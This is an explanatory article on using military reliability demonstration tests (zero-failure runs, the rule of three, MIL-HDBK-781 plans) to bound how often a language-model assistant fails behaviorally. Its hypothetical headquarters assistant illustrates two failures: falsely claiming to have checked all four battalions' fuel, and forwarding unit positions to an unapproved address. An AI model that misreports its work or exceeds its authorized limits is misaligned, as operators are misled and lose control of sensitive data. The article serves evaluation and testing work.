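# Reliability demonstration tests for behavioral failures in language models

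## What a reliability demonstration is, and what would fail one in a language model

A reliability demonstration test has a pass rule fixed in advance and is meant to show that a product fails no more often than its buyer can accept. Armed forces have bought radios, engines and missiles on this basis for decades. Testers run the equipment for a set number of firings or hours, count the failures, and accept the equipment if the count supports the required failure rate at a stated level of confidence. They can apply the same procedure to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language and can operate other software. The failures of interest in a language model are behavioral, meaning that the model misleads its user or carries out a request it should have refused.

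A reliability demonstration test counts failures the same way for a missile and a language model. Doubts about using it on models concern its assumptions, above all that a model behaves the same way during a test as in deployment. To understand those doubts, readers first need to know how the test works, which is easiest to see with hardware.

### Demonstrating, estimating and repairing

A *trial* is a complete run from a fresh start, which a tester scores as failure or no failure. For example, one attempt to light one hand-held emergency flare is a trial. The *true failure rate*, written p, is the probability that a trial under the stated conditions ends in failure. Nobody can observe p directly. In this example, it is the chance that a flare from a given production line fails to light when a sailor strikes it.

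A laboratory that wants to estimate p might strike 400 flares, see 6 duds, and report a rate of 1.5 percent with a margin of error. It doesn't have to decide whether the flares pass or fail. An engineer at the factory might use the same duds to improve the flare. If she opens them, finds damp in the primer, and changes the seal, the count of 6 in 400 no longer describes the flares the factory makes. Engineers call the improvement from such repairs reliability growth, and the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study that the US Department of Defense requested, is largely about how to increase it.

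A reliability demonstration helps a buyer decide whether to accept a product. Before testing any flares, the buyer and maker agree on a *tolerance*, the failure rate at or above which the buyer ought to reject, and on a rule for passing. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 100, and the rule is to strike 300 flares and accept only if all 300 light. A single dud fails the product, even though one dud in 300 is an estimated failure rate of a third of a percent, well inside the tolerance. They have to set the rule before seeing the results, even if it seems harsh, because if a tester keeps striking flares until the tally looks good, nobody can calculate how often that procedure accepts bad flares.

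Defense acquisition keeps these activities separate, at least on paper. In developmental testing, which can last years, government testers look for faults while the design can still change. In operational testing, which follows and typically lasts a few months, ordinary operators use the system under realistic conditions, and officials then compare its measured performance with the requirement. The National Research Council panel warned against relying on this short phase to find many of the remaining faults. At the panel's 2011 workshop, officials reported that 30 percent of the 170 systems that the Pentagon's director of operational testing had overseen since 1985 had not demonstrated their required reliability. In half of the 52 system evaluations that the director sent to Congress for 2006 to 2011, reliability was below the threshold. The department cancelled none of the systems, treating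 a failed demonstration as only one input to its purchase decisions. A failed demonstration also doesn't prove that a system is unreliable, since a reliable system can fail its test by chance.

### Confidence and the two risks

The 300-flare rule can go wrong in two directions, and each has a name. *Consumer's risk* is the probability that a system exactly at the tolerance passes. A flare that fails 1 time in 100 lights with probability 0.99, so the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 0.049. Roughly 5 times in 100, then, the buyer accepts flares that are just bad enough to deserve rejection. Worse flares get through less often: at a true failure rate of 2 in 100 the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. The *confidence* of the test is whatever remains after subtracting the consumer's risk from 100 percent, here 95 percent. (A short formula turns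 a tolerance and a confidence into a number of trials, and 300 is its answer in round figures.)

*Producer's risk* is the probability that a system exactly at its design target fails the test. The design target is a failure rate, lower than the tolerance, at which the product should usually pass. If the factory builds flares that fail only 1 time in 1,000, a tenth of the tolerated rate, the chance of 300 straight successes is still only 0.74, so the test rejects these flares about one time in four. A test this short protects the buyer far better than the maker. The military handbook MIL-HDBK-781 includes plans that allow some failures but require longer testing.

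The probability that a product is good, given that it passed, depends on how many of the candidates were good to begin with. People often mistake the test's "95 percent confidence" for this probability. If 900 of 1,000 flare designs are bad, sitting exactly at the tolerance, and the other 100 are excellent, failing 1 time in 10,000, the 300-flare test passes about 44 of the bad designs and 97 of the excellent ones. A buyer who picks one of the passing designs then has about a 69 percent chance of getting an excellent one. If instead 100 designs are bad and 900 are excellent, about 5 bad designs and 873 excellent ones pass, and the buyer's chance rises above 99 percent.

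The test and its confidence level were the same in both cases. The 95 percent describes how the test performs over many uses on products at the tolerance. To estimate the probability that this particular product is good, the buyer also has to judge how common good products were to begin with, which is not part of the classical test.

### A headquarters assistant

A language model might assist the staff of a military headquarters by reading incoming reports, querying databases of supplies and unit positions, drafting orders, and sending messages over approved channels. Separate software logs every query and action along with its result. A trial is one complete task, through to the last action, which the model starts with no memory of earlier tasks. The tester scores the whole record because the model can make an unauthorized query and still give a correct final answer.

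Failure A is deception, in which the model tells the operator something that its tool log contradicts. For example, an officer asks whether all four battalions have enough fuel, and the model answers that it has checked all four when the log shows queries for only two.

Failure B is unsafe compliance, in which the model carries out a request outside its authorized limits. For example, a liaison officer asks it to forward unit positions to an address not on the approved list, and it sends them.

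Failure A does not require intent, although the everyday meaning of deception implies it. A careless misstatement about the fuel check counts the same as a calculated one, because a tester can compare a statement with a log but cannot inspect a motive. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also work from observable conduct. They sort AI failures into four levels, from faults in a technical component up to faults in a network of systems and its governance. Both A and B belong at the third level, "agentic conduct", which covers violations of requirements such as honesty and authorization. The cause may lie at a lower level. For instance, the model may make things up, which is a fault at the first level. One incident can span several levels in their scheme, but the test counts a failure the same way whatever its cause.

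Scoring Failure B requires a written statement of the limits. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an AI agent the kind of standing procedures that a junior human operator would get: permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping or asking for help, and steps that need a human's confirmation. Without such a document, two testers could score the same forwarded message differently and both have reasonable grounds.

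A refusal, or a referral to a human, is not a failure under either definition. A model that refused every request would therefore pass any demonstration against Failure B but be useless, so the assistant would need a separate test of whether it is helpful. Defense testers separate effectiveness, which is whether a system can do its job when everything works, from suitability, which includes reliability. The National Research Council panel agreed that effectiveness should come first.

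We use tolerances of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 trials for both failures. If the headquarters gives the model 500 tasks a day, the model fails about five times a day at 1 in 100, once every two days at 1 in 1,000, and about once every 200 days at 1 in 100,000. The buyer should choose a tolerance based on the harm a failure would cause. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and observe that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. A headquarters might tolerate false statements about fuel checks at a rate it could never accept for leaked positions.

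### What a failure-rate claim has to contain

Pan and colleagues draw reliability as a triangle, in which a claim is valid only with a failure definition, an operational envelope (the conditions under which the claim holds) and documented evidence. By that standard, "The assistant deceives its operator less than once in 1,000 tasks" is incomplete on its own. Earlier, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, listed failure, time and environment as the key elements. Time is an awkward measure for software, which does not wear out, so they suggested counting calls to the algorithm instead of hours. Counting trials follows the same idea.

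The failure definition has to settle borderline cases before the first trial. Suppose the logged value is 412 liters and the model writes "about 400". Or suppose the model writes that a message has been sent after a failed attempt, and a second attempt succeeds a minute later. If the test permits no failures, the scoring of one such case can decide the outcome, and a team that scores it after seeing the results is in effect choosing whether the model passes. Scorers can also make mistakes under a good definition, but that is a separate problem. Hardware programs have been lax about definitions too. The National Research Council panel found no requirement for consistent failure definitions and scoring criteria across developmental and operational testing.

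The envelope covers the intended users, the mix of inputs, the tools, the expected drift in context and any adversaries. Without it, p has no definite value. For example, if 1 percent of requests at the headquarters fall outside the model's limits and the model carries out 5 percent of those, Failure B occurs in 1 in 2,000 trials over all tasks, but in 1 in 20 trials when the test contains only out-of-limits requests. Both are true failure rates of the same model, but the first meets a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and the second exceeds even 1 in 100. A claim that omits the mix of requests could therefore be based on either rate, and the same model could be said to pass or fail.

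Test conditions can also be less demanding than actual use. Paul Ellner told the National Research Council panel that a substantial percentage of defense systems were much less reliable in operational testing than in developmental testing. Developmental tests generally follow a script, and typical users often take no part in them.

Evidence of reliability must include a record of the trials as well as the failures. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California's road tests of autonomous vehicles from December 2017 to November 2019, in which companies reported each time a vehicle left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per 1,000 miles (0.593 versus 0.083). Collections of incident stories don't record how many uses went well, so they can't provide a failure rate. For example, Hong and colleagues found 72 reliability-related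 events among 126 entries in a public database of AI incidents, 29 of them involving deaths or injuries, but these counts don't show how often the systems failed per use.

Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues say that when a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the developer should document the change and retest whatever it affects. A missile design may stay unchanged for years, but if the assistant's supplier updates the model every month, a test passed in March doesn't demonstrate the reliability of the model the headquarters runs in April.

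The triangle is a proposal, made in a perspective paper, about what a claim should contain. The paper's worked examples concern road vehicles, an image classifier and simulated perception modules, and the data repository behind them holds no records of language-model agents. Applying the triangle to the headquarters assistant is an extension, but a fairly natural one, since Pan and colleagues ask for agent failures to be defined in advance and logged with the number of task-hours or tool calls.

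### What US defense rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the general rules for operational testing. Testers must evaluate a system representative of the one the department will field, with trained operators, under conditions representative of real operations. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent they would in real missions. The provisions on planning and analysis require statistical methods and mention Bayesian ones, but don't set a confidence level.

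A companion document of the same date, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Several of its requirements suit a demonstration test well. Testers must have an independent dataset that shares no instances with the data developers used for training, validation or testing, and they may not show it to the developers. The dataset must represent operational use, include new kinds of examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Program managers must plan for the period after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger new testing.

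However, the manual sets no numerical confidence requirement and no maximum failure rate. It comes closest in stating that testing *may* include enlarging the independent dataset to cover the operational space "with statistical significance", but it gives no significance level and no quantity to test.

The manual does not yet cover the headquarters assistant. It excludes generative AI, including language models, along with reinforcement learning and other advanced types, until test procedures for them mature. It still lists hallucinations, though, among the conditions that test plans must account for. The general instruction has no such exclusion, so the assistant would still need operational testing if the department bought it through the Defense Acquisition System.

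As of July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still showed the AI manual with its original date, no recorded change and no successor. Instruction 5000.98 directs testers of AI-enabled systems to a manual numbered 5000.97, which is not on that list; this is probably a drafting error. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier phase of testing. According to CSIAC (2025), a defense information center, instructions and manuals set the requirements, and guidebooks give practitioners the detail on how to meet them.

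A program office buying the assistant would therefore have to choose the tolerance and the confidence itself. Both fit naturally in the program's requirements and test plans, where the AI manual already puts performance metrics and the planned growth of the test dataset.

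## The case for zero-failure tests: success runs and the rule of three

Once a program office has chosen a tolerance and a confidence, a short formula gives n, the smallest number of trials that meets both. The tester runs n trials and accepts the model only if none of them fails. Engineers call this a *zero-failure test* or a *success-run test*. The test of 300 flares was one example. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997), a review of the method, defines a success run as a series of n independent tests without failure.

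### From a tolerance to a number of trials

A model with a true failure rate of p gets through one trial without failure with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, these probabilities multiply. The model then gets through all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. (Batches of near-identical prompts can break the independence assumption.)

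The buyer wants this probability to be small for every model at or above the tolerance, p_max. Of those models, the one exactly at the tolerance is the most likely to pass, so it is enough to control the risk there. At confidence C the buyer accepts a consumer's risk of 1 − C, which gives the equation

(1 − p_max)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p_max)

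To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100, a tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07 trials without a failure, rounded up to 299. In Jose's (2023) examples for quality engineers, 22 samples without a failure are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that a process is at least 90 percent reliable, and 59 are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least 95 percent reliable.

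| Tolerance | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 23,025 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 160,943 | 230,258 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,609,438 | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 |

Cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 80 to 95 percent takes a little less than twice as many.

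The table includes an 80 percent column because testers often use that confidence level. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, notes that programs often set the consumer's risk at 20 percent to save on testing. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide from a US defense test center, recommends 10 percent or less but describes 20 percent as common. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) has no default, and its *Reliability Test Planning* leaves it to each program to justify its own risks.

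A buyer could also base the standard on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator starts with even odds that the model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. To justify deployment, this regulator needs 915 trials without a failure if the higher rate is 1 in 100 and 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, about three times the figures in the 95 percent column.

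### Sizing the test for the headquarters assistant

For Failure A, in which the assistant tells an officer something its tool log contradicts, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence requires 2,995 complete tasks without a contradiction. The headquarters generates that many in six days, at 500 tasks a day. A tolerance of 1 in 100,000 would require about 600 days of tasks.

A test laboratory can run many copies of the same model in parallel on simulated tasks instead of waiting for real ones. If each task takes two minutes, a hundred copies finish 2,995 tasks in an hour and 299,572 in a little over four days, though scoring the records may well take longer than producing them.

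The same arithmetic applies to Failure B, carrying out a request outside the assistant's limits, but what the result means depends on the mix of requests. If 1 percent are out of limits, as before, 2,995 ordinary tasks contain only about 30 of them. A clean run supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 over all tasks, but for out-of-limits requests alone, it only supports a rate below about 9.5 percent. An officer worried about a hostile user who sends only out-of-limits requests would care about the second figure.

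### The rule of three and the exact bound

Testers often have the number of trials first and want to know what a clean result is worth. The same equation, solved for p instead of n, gives the *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the stated confidence:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

The *rule of three* says that after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The exact bound p satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the rule gives 1 percent and the exact bound is 0.994 percent. After 20, the rule gives 15 percent and the exact bound is 13.9 percent, so the rule is slightly conservative for small samples.

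The rule of three became known through medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. They recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients.

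The Clopper-Pearson interval works for any number of failures. Its one-sided upper limit after x failures in n trials is the failure rate p at which x or fewer failures would occur with probability 1 − C. With no failures, that probability is (1 − p)^n, so the limit equals the success-run bound, which the rule of three approximates. The limit rises quickly once failures appear. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which uses the same sample-size formula, the 90 percent bound for 300 cases is 0.8 percent after no unsafe outcomes, 1.3 percent after one and 5.1 percent after ten.

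Two reports of "95 percent confidence" can differ because some authors use a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the permitted error for a lower limit. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define their interval this way and keep the halved error even when they see no failures. For 520 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 percent if one-sided and 0.71 percent if two-sided. Demonstrating a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 failure-free trials with the one-sided bound and 3,688 with the two-sided one. An acceptance test checks only whether the rate is too high, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, but the test plan should state which one it uses.

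Nazeri and colleagues also show that a bound can apply only under narrow conditions. They sampled a model's answers to one fixed prompt repeatedly, so their p describes that prompt alone. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. If the laboratory tests the assistant at one temperature and the headquarters runs it at another, the laboratory's bound doesn't apply at the headquarters.

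### What the test has in its favor

The best argument for the zero-failure test is that a buyer needs to know very little about a language model to use it. The derivation used no facts about the model's design or training data, and no theory of why it fails. This is useful because nobody can yet inspect a large model and tell how often it will deceive its operator.

The formula applies unchanged when the model fails at different rates on different kinds of task, as long as the tester draws each task at random from the ordinary mix. Suppose the assistant misreports its work only when two databases disagree, which happens in 1 percent of tasks, and that it misreports in one in ten of those cases. Each trial then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure.

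The pass rule is also easy to set in advance. SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter of a British manual on defense reliability, requires both parties to agree on unambiguous requirements before a demonstration starts. With a zero-failure rule, the parties can't later argue over how many failures were too many, though they can still argue over whether a particular trial failed.

Finally, a zero-failure test turns "no failures observed", which could describe ten trials or ten thousand, into an upper bound on the failure rate. Zero failures in 520 trials, the size of one public set of harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. Zero in 2,100 gives 0.14 percent, or about 1 in 701. Kaur points out that AI laboratories already have everything they need to report such bounds. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a very small AI evaluation that reported one.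 The evaluation had a preset tolerance of 20 percent, found no false admissions among 20 components, and passed with an upper bound of 13.9 percent. Fourteen components with no false admissions would have been enough for that tolerance. The paper claims only a bounded rate under its own sampling conditions, not an evaluator free of false positives.

Kaur goes further and argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur compares a model that fails 1 percent of the time with one that fails half as often. A clean run of 520 trials favors the better model by a factor of about 14, which on Kaur's logarithmic scale is 1.4 times the evidence from a single failure. But a single failure in 520 trials also favors the better model, by a factor of about seven, because the worse model would be expected to fail about five times. The comparison shows that a clean run is informative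 about fairly common failures, but not that it outweighs evidence of danger.

Language models suit this kind of test better than most hardware does. The British manual requires test items that represent the production version and stay at a fixed build standard throughout, and it warns that testing thousands of items is practical only with mass production. A supplier can freeze a model and copy it exactly, and a trial doesn't use it up. *Sample size required for no failures*, a page in the manual for the software library *reliability*, gives an example in which a buyer needs 2,995 LEDs to demonstrate 99.9 percent reliability, and the test uses up each LED's working life. The British manual also says the test should represent typical operational use, which is a harder condition for a language model to meet.

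### The cost to a good model

As the flares showed, a test that allows no failures can reject a product whose failure rate is within tolerance. The table gives the chance of passing such a test with 2,995 trials, the number needed to demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence.

| True failure rate | Times better than the tolerance | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
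|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 1 in 58,400 | 58 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 97% | 3% |

A test's *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. DOT&E tells programs to include these curves in their test plans, and one curve in its example is for a test that allows no failures.

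The 58 comes from the same algebra as the sample size. For a producer's risk of 5 percent, a model at the design target, p_good, must pass with probability 0.95, so (1 − p_good)^n = 0.95. The *discrimination ratio* is the tolerance divided by the design target. For small failure rates, it is close to ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 58.4. The number of trials cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 as for 1 in 1,000,000. Relaxing the producer's risk to 20 percent lowers the ratio to about 13. If both risks are 20 percent, which Roltsch describes as a common choice, the ratio is about 7.

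SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans* gives 1.5 to 3 as the usual range of discrimination ratios for practical test plans, with 2 a common choice. At a ratio of 2, the supplier builds the assistant to have half the tolerated failure rate, and it would still fail the zero-failure test nearly four times in five.

Extra testing hurts the maker when no failures are allowed, though it usually helps both sides. If a cautious buyer doubles the test to 5,990 trials, the model with a failure rate one-tenth of the tolerance fails the test 45 percent of the time, up from 26 percent.

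Defense testers have had the same problem with hardware. Truett considers a requirement of at most 10 percent failures and a vendor whose system fails 5 percent of the time. In a test of 50 trials with one failure allowed, that system passes 28 percent of the time. He attributes this to programs setting a single required value, with no separate level at which a system ought to pass. In a DOT&E example measured in miles driven, a plan that allows one failure at a 10 percent consumer's risk has a producer's risk of 58 percent.

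One failure in 2,995 trials gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 in 630 on the failure rate, so the buyer can't accept the model under the agreed rule. The developer may well have a good model and will want to run the test again.

### Starting over after a failure

Suppose the assistant misreports a fuel check on trial 1,200, the developer calls it a fluke, and the tester restarts the count from zero. A model exactly at the tolerance has a 5 percent chance of getting through any one run of 2,995 trials without a failure, but a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts and a more than even chance in fourteen. If the tester keeps restarting indefinitely, the model is certain to pass eventually.

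Restarting also takes little time when the tests are automated. If a model's failure rate equals the tolerance, a tester who starts over immediately after each failure would need about 19,000 trials, on average, to get a clean run of 2,995. A hundred copies working in parallel on two-minute tasks would finish in a little over six hours. The tester could then truthfully report that the model completed 2,995 consecutive trials without failure, while leaving out about 19 earlier failures. Someone who saw the whole record would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is the tolerance.

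Other ways of rescuing a failed test are easier to defend but still reduce confidence in the result. The US Army's *RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008), a procedure for testing equipment, requires a test to run without failure for 2.3 times the required average time between failures to give 90 percent confidence. (The 2.3 is −ln(0.10), the same number that produces the 90 percent column in the first table.) After one failure, the tester would have to extend the test to 4.0 times the requirement. This counts the failure, which is much better than starting over. But if the tester always stops at 2.3 when there are no failures and extends the test when there has been one, the equipment has two chances to pass. Equipment that exactly meets the requirement then passes about 14 percent of the time instead of 10. The Army procedure recommends planning a longer test from the start when failures are likely,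 which avoids this problem.

After a failure, a tester might instead keep the same number of trials and lower the confidence level. One failure in 2,995 trials supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 80 percent confidence, which is a respectable level in defense testing. But a tester who would have claimed 95 percent confidence after no failures and 80 percent after one was prepared to accept either result, so the buyer's risk was 20 percent from the start. The engineering site Accendo Reliability advises against changing the confidence level after a failure, and its writer recalls a professor who called the practice evil.

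A repaired model, by contrast, is a new product and may deserve a new test, but the number of attempts still matters. If a developer makes ten repairs that achieve nothing, the chance that at least one of the ten versions passes is the same 40 percent. The retest also needs new tasks, because a developer who has seen the tasks the model failed may have fixed only those failures.

The remedy is to agree on the number of attempts in advance and divide the consumer's risk among them. Two attempts at 2.5 percent each keep the total risk within 5 percent, and each attempt needs 3,688 trials. The British manual says that a demonstration isn't worth its cost unless it is clear what will happen after a rejection, and it advises project managers to consider beforehand the political pressure to ignore a rejection.

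### Testing for many kinds of failure

A 95 percent confidence level applies to one test. If a laboratory tests a model separately for 20 kinds of failure, and the model's failure rate is exactly at the tolerance for each, the chance that at least one test produces no failures is 64 percent. On average, one of the 20 will. A supplier who advertised only that result would mislead the buyer, even though the bound was calculated correctly. With only Failures A and B, the chance of at least one undeserved pass is about 10 percent.

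Some researchers correct for this when they compare AI systems. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, did so in a comparison rather than a demonstration test. One way of running the models had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, and the plain version had 1. If the two were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time (p = 0.116). Correcting for the study's other safety comparisons raised the p-value to 0.579, and the paper treats the gap only as a hypothesis for later work.

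In a zero-failure test, the simplest correction for testing several failure types is to divide the consumer's risk by the number of types. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, each test needs 3,688 trials for two types and 5,989 for 20, which is twice the uncorrected number. The correction keeps the chance of one or more undeserved passes within 5 percent, so the buyer can rely on any of the individual results.

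No correction is needed if the buyer will accept the model only when it passes every test. A model that should be rejected has a failure rate at or above the tolerance for at least one type. It has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that type, so its chance of passing every test is also at most 5 percent. The drawback for the maker is that a good model can easily be rejected. A model whose failure rate is a tenth of the tolerance on all 20 types would pass all 20 separate tests only about once in 400 attempts.

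For the headquarters assistant, the tester can avoid most of this by scoring every task for both failures. If 2,995 tasks show neither A nor B, then at 95 percent confidence the rate of tasks with at least one of the failures is below 1 in 1,000, so the rate for each failure must be too. The tester would still need a separate test to bound the fraction of forbidden requests that the assistant carries out.

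## Test plans that allow failures: MIL-HDBK-781 applied to language models

A test that allows some failures can pass good models more often than a zero-failure test, but it needs more trials to give the buyer the same protection. MIL-HDBK-781 has tables of such plans for electronic equipment, listing the length of each test and the number of failures allowed. Test length is given in operating hours, so applying the tables to a language model requires replacing hours with trials.

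### From binding standard to guidance

The mathematics behind the tables dates from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Sequential Analysis* (1947), Abraham Wald described tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In 1955, Benjamin Epstein and Milton Sobel adapted these tests to equipment that fails at a constant rate. A military standard, MIL-STD-781, contained numbered test plans for electronics, and purchase specifications could make them binding. For example, *MIL-C-81360(AS)* required the supplier to pass Plan V of the standard for qualification and Plan VI for later samples.

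By 1987 the standard had a companion handbook, MIL-HDBK-781. According to a foreword reproduced by Reliability Analytics Corporation, the handbook's test plans were for use with the tasks in the standard. The Department of Defense's 1996 revision, MIL-HDBK-781A (*Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production*), replaced both documents. It is for guidance only, so a contractor doesn't have to comply with it even if a contract cites it as a requirement. A program office that wants to use one of its plans would do better to write the number of trials and the permitted failures into the contract.

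The change came during a period of acquisition reform. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told the National Research Council panel that reforms in the mid-1990s eliminated sets of military standards and cut the staff who oversaw reliability. He said the department's reliability problem became very serious at that time. Similar plans remain in civilian use. The standard E2696-21 (ASTM, 2021) covers life tests based on a constant failure rate, including sequential tests.

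### Counting trials instead of hours

The handbook measures reliability by *mean time between failures* (MTBF), the total operating time divided by the number of failures. A radio that runs for 5,000 hours and fails four times has an observed MTBF of 1,250 hours. Each test plan uses two MTBF values. The plan should usually reject equipment at the *lower test MTBF*, which is unacceptable, and pass equipment at the *upper test MTBF*, which is acceptable and realistically attainable.

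For a language model, the test values are measured in trials. The tolerance p_max is one divided by the lower test value, and the design target p_good is one divided by the upper. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a lower test value of 1,000 trials. At a discrimination ratio of 2, the upper test value is 2,000 trials, and the design target is 1 in 2,000.

The handbook assumes that times between failures follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of failure in the next hour is the same however long the equipment has been running. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−t/MTBF). In an example from DOT&E, a howitzer must have a 75 percent chance of completing an 18-hour mission without failure. Since e^(−18/62.5) is 0.75, this requirement is equivalent to an MTBF of 62.5 hours.

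The equivalent assumption for a language model is that every trial has the same chance of failure, p. This is arguably more natural for a language model than for a howitzer, because a frozen model that starts each task afresh doesn't wear out. The assumption would not hold if the supplier updated the model or the mix of tasks changed during the test. A plan that counts trials also treats a two-minute query and a two-hour planning task alike, so the test conditions should specify the mix of task lengths.

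The same conversion turns a requirement for a whole day into a requirement for one task. If the headquarters assistant handles 500 tasks a day and fails on 1 in 1,000, it has a 61 percent chance of completing a day without a failure. Applying the howitzer's 75 percent standard to a day's work would require a failure rate of about 1 in 1,740. A commander who wanted a 99 percent chance of a day without a failure would need a rate of about 1 in 50,000.

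### A fixed number of trials

A *fixed-duration plan* sets the test length and the maximum number of failures allowed. To choose these numbers, a tester starts by allowing no failures and calculates how many trials will hold the consumer's risk to the agreed level. If the producer's risk is then too high, the tester allows one more failure, lengthens the test to bring the consumer's risk back down, and checks the producer's risk again.

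The Department of Defense handbook works through a case with both risks at 20 percent and a discrimination ratio of 2. Its figures, converted to a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, give a test of about 1,600 trials when no failures are allowed. That test rejects a model at the design target 55 percent of the time. With one failure allowed, the test takes about 3,000 trials and still rejects that model 44 percent of the time. The producer's risk falls to 20 percent only when the test allows five failures and runs for 7,800 trials.

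The chance of passing comes from the Poisson formula, which gives the probability of seeing k failures when the expected number is m:

probability of k failures = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

Here m is the number of trials multiplied by the true failure rate. The chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities for every k from zero to the permitted number of failures. The binomial formula is exact for pass/fail trials, but at failure rates this low the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

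Plan XII-D in the handbook has nominal risks of 10 percent and a ratio of 2. It lasts 18.8 times the lower test value, accepts with 13 or fewer failures, and rejects with 14. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, that is 18,800 trials. A model exactly at the tolerance would average 18.8 failures and, by the formula, have a 10.6 percent chance of 13 or fewer. A model at the design target would average 9.4 failures and have a 9.6 percent chance of 14 or more. Both probabilities match the true risks in the handbook's table.

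Thirteen failures in 18,800 trials is a rate of about 1 in 1,450, so to pass, the model must fail noticeably less often than the tolerance allows. To show what the extra trials achieve, the next table compares the operating characteristic curve of Plan XII-D with that of a 2,302-trial zero-failure test, which has about the same consumer's risk.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing Plan XII-D (18,800 trials, up to 13 failures) | Chance of passing the zero-failure test (2,302 trials) |
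|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | under 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 800 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 62% | 22% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 32% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 99% | 46% |

Plan XII-D has a much steeper curve than the zero-failure test. A model with half the tolerated failure rate passes nine times in ten, compared with about one time in three under the zero-failure test. Plan XII-D is also better at rejecting models somewhat worse than the tolerance, which helps the buyer, but it requires about eight times as many trials.

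Other plans in the handbook make different trades. With trials in place of hours and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, six of them look like this:

| Plan | Discrimination ratio | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk | Trials | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IX-D | 1.5 | 12.0% | 9.9% | 45,000 | 36 |
| XII-D | 2 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 18,800 | 13 |
| XIV-D | 2 | 19.9% | 21.0% | 7,800 | 5 |
| XV-D | 3 | 9.4% | 9.9% | 9,300 | 5 |
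| XVII-D | 3 | 17.5% | 19.7% | 4,300 | 2 |
| XXI-D | 3 | 30.7% | 33.3% | 1,100 | 0 |

Doubling the discrimination ratio saves more trials than doubling both risks. With both risks at roughly 10 percent, raising the ratio from 1.5 to 3 cuts the test from 45,000 trials to 9,300, so developers have a practical reason to build a model three times better than required if they can. Plan XXI-D, a zero-failure test, is one of the handbook's high-risk plans. Test length is inversely proportional to the tolerated failure rate, so Plan XII-D would take 1.88 million trials at a tolerance of 1 in 100,000.

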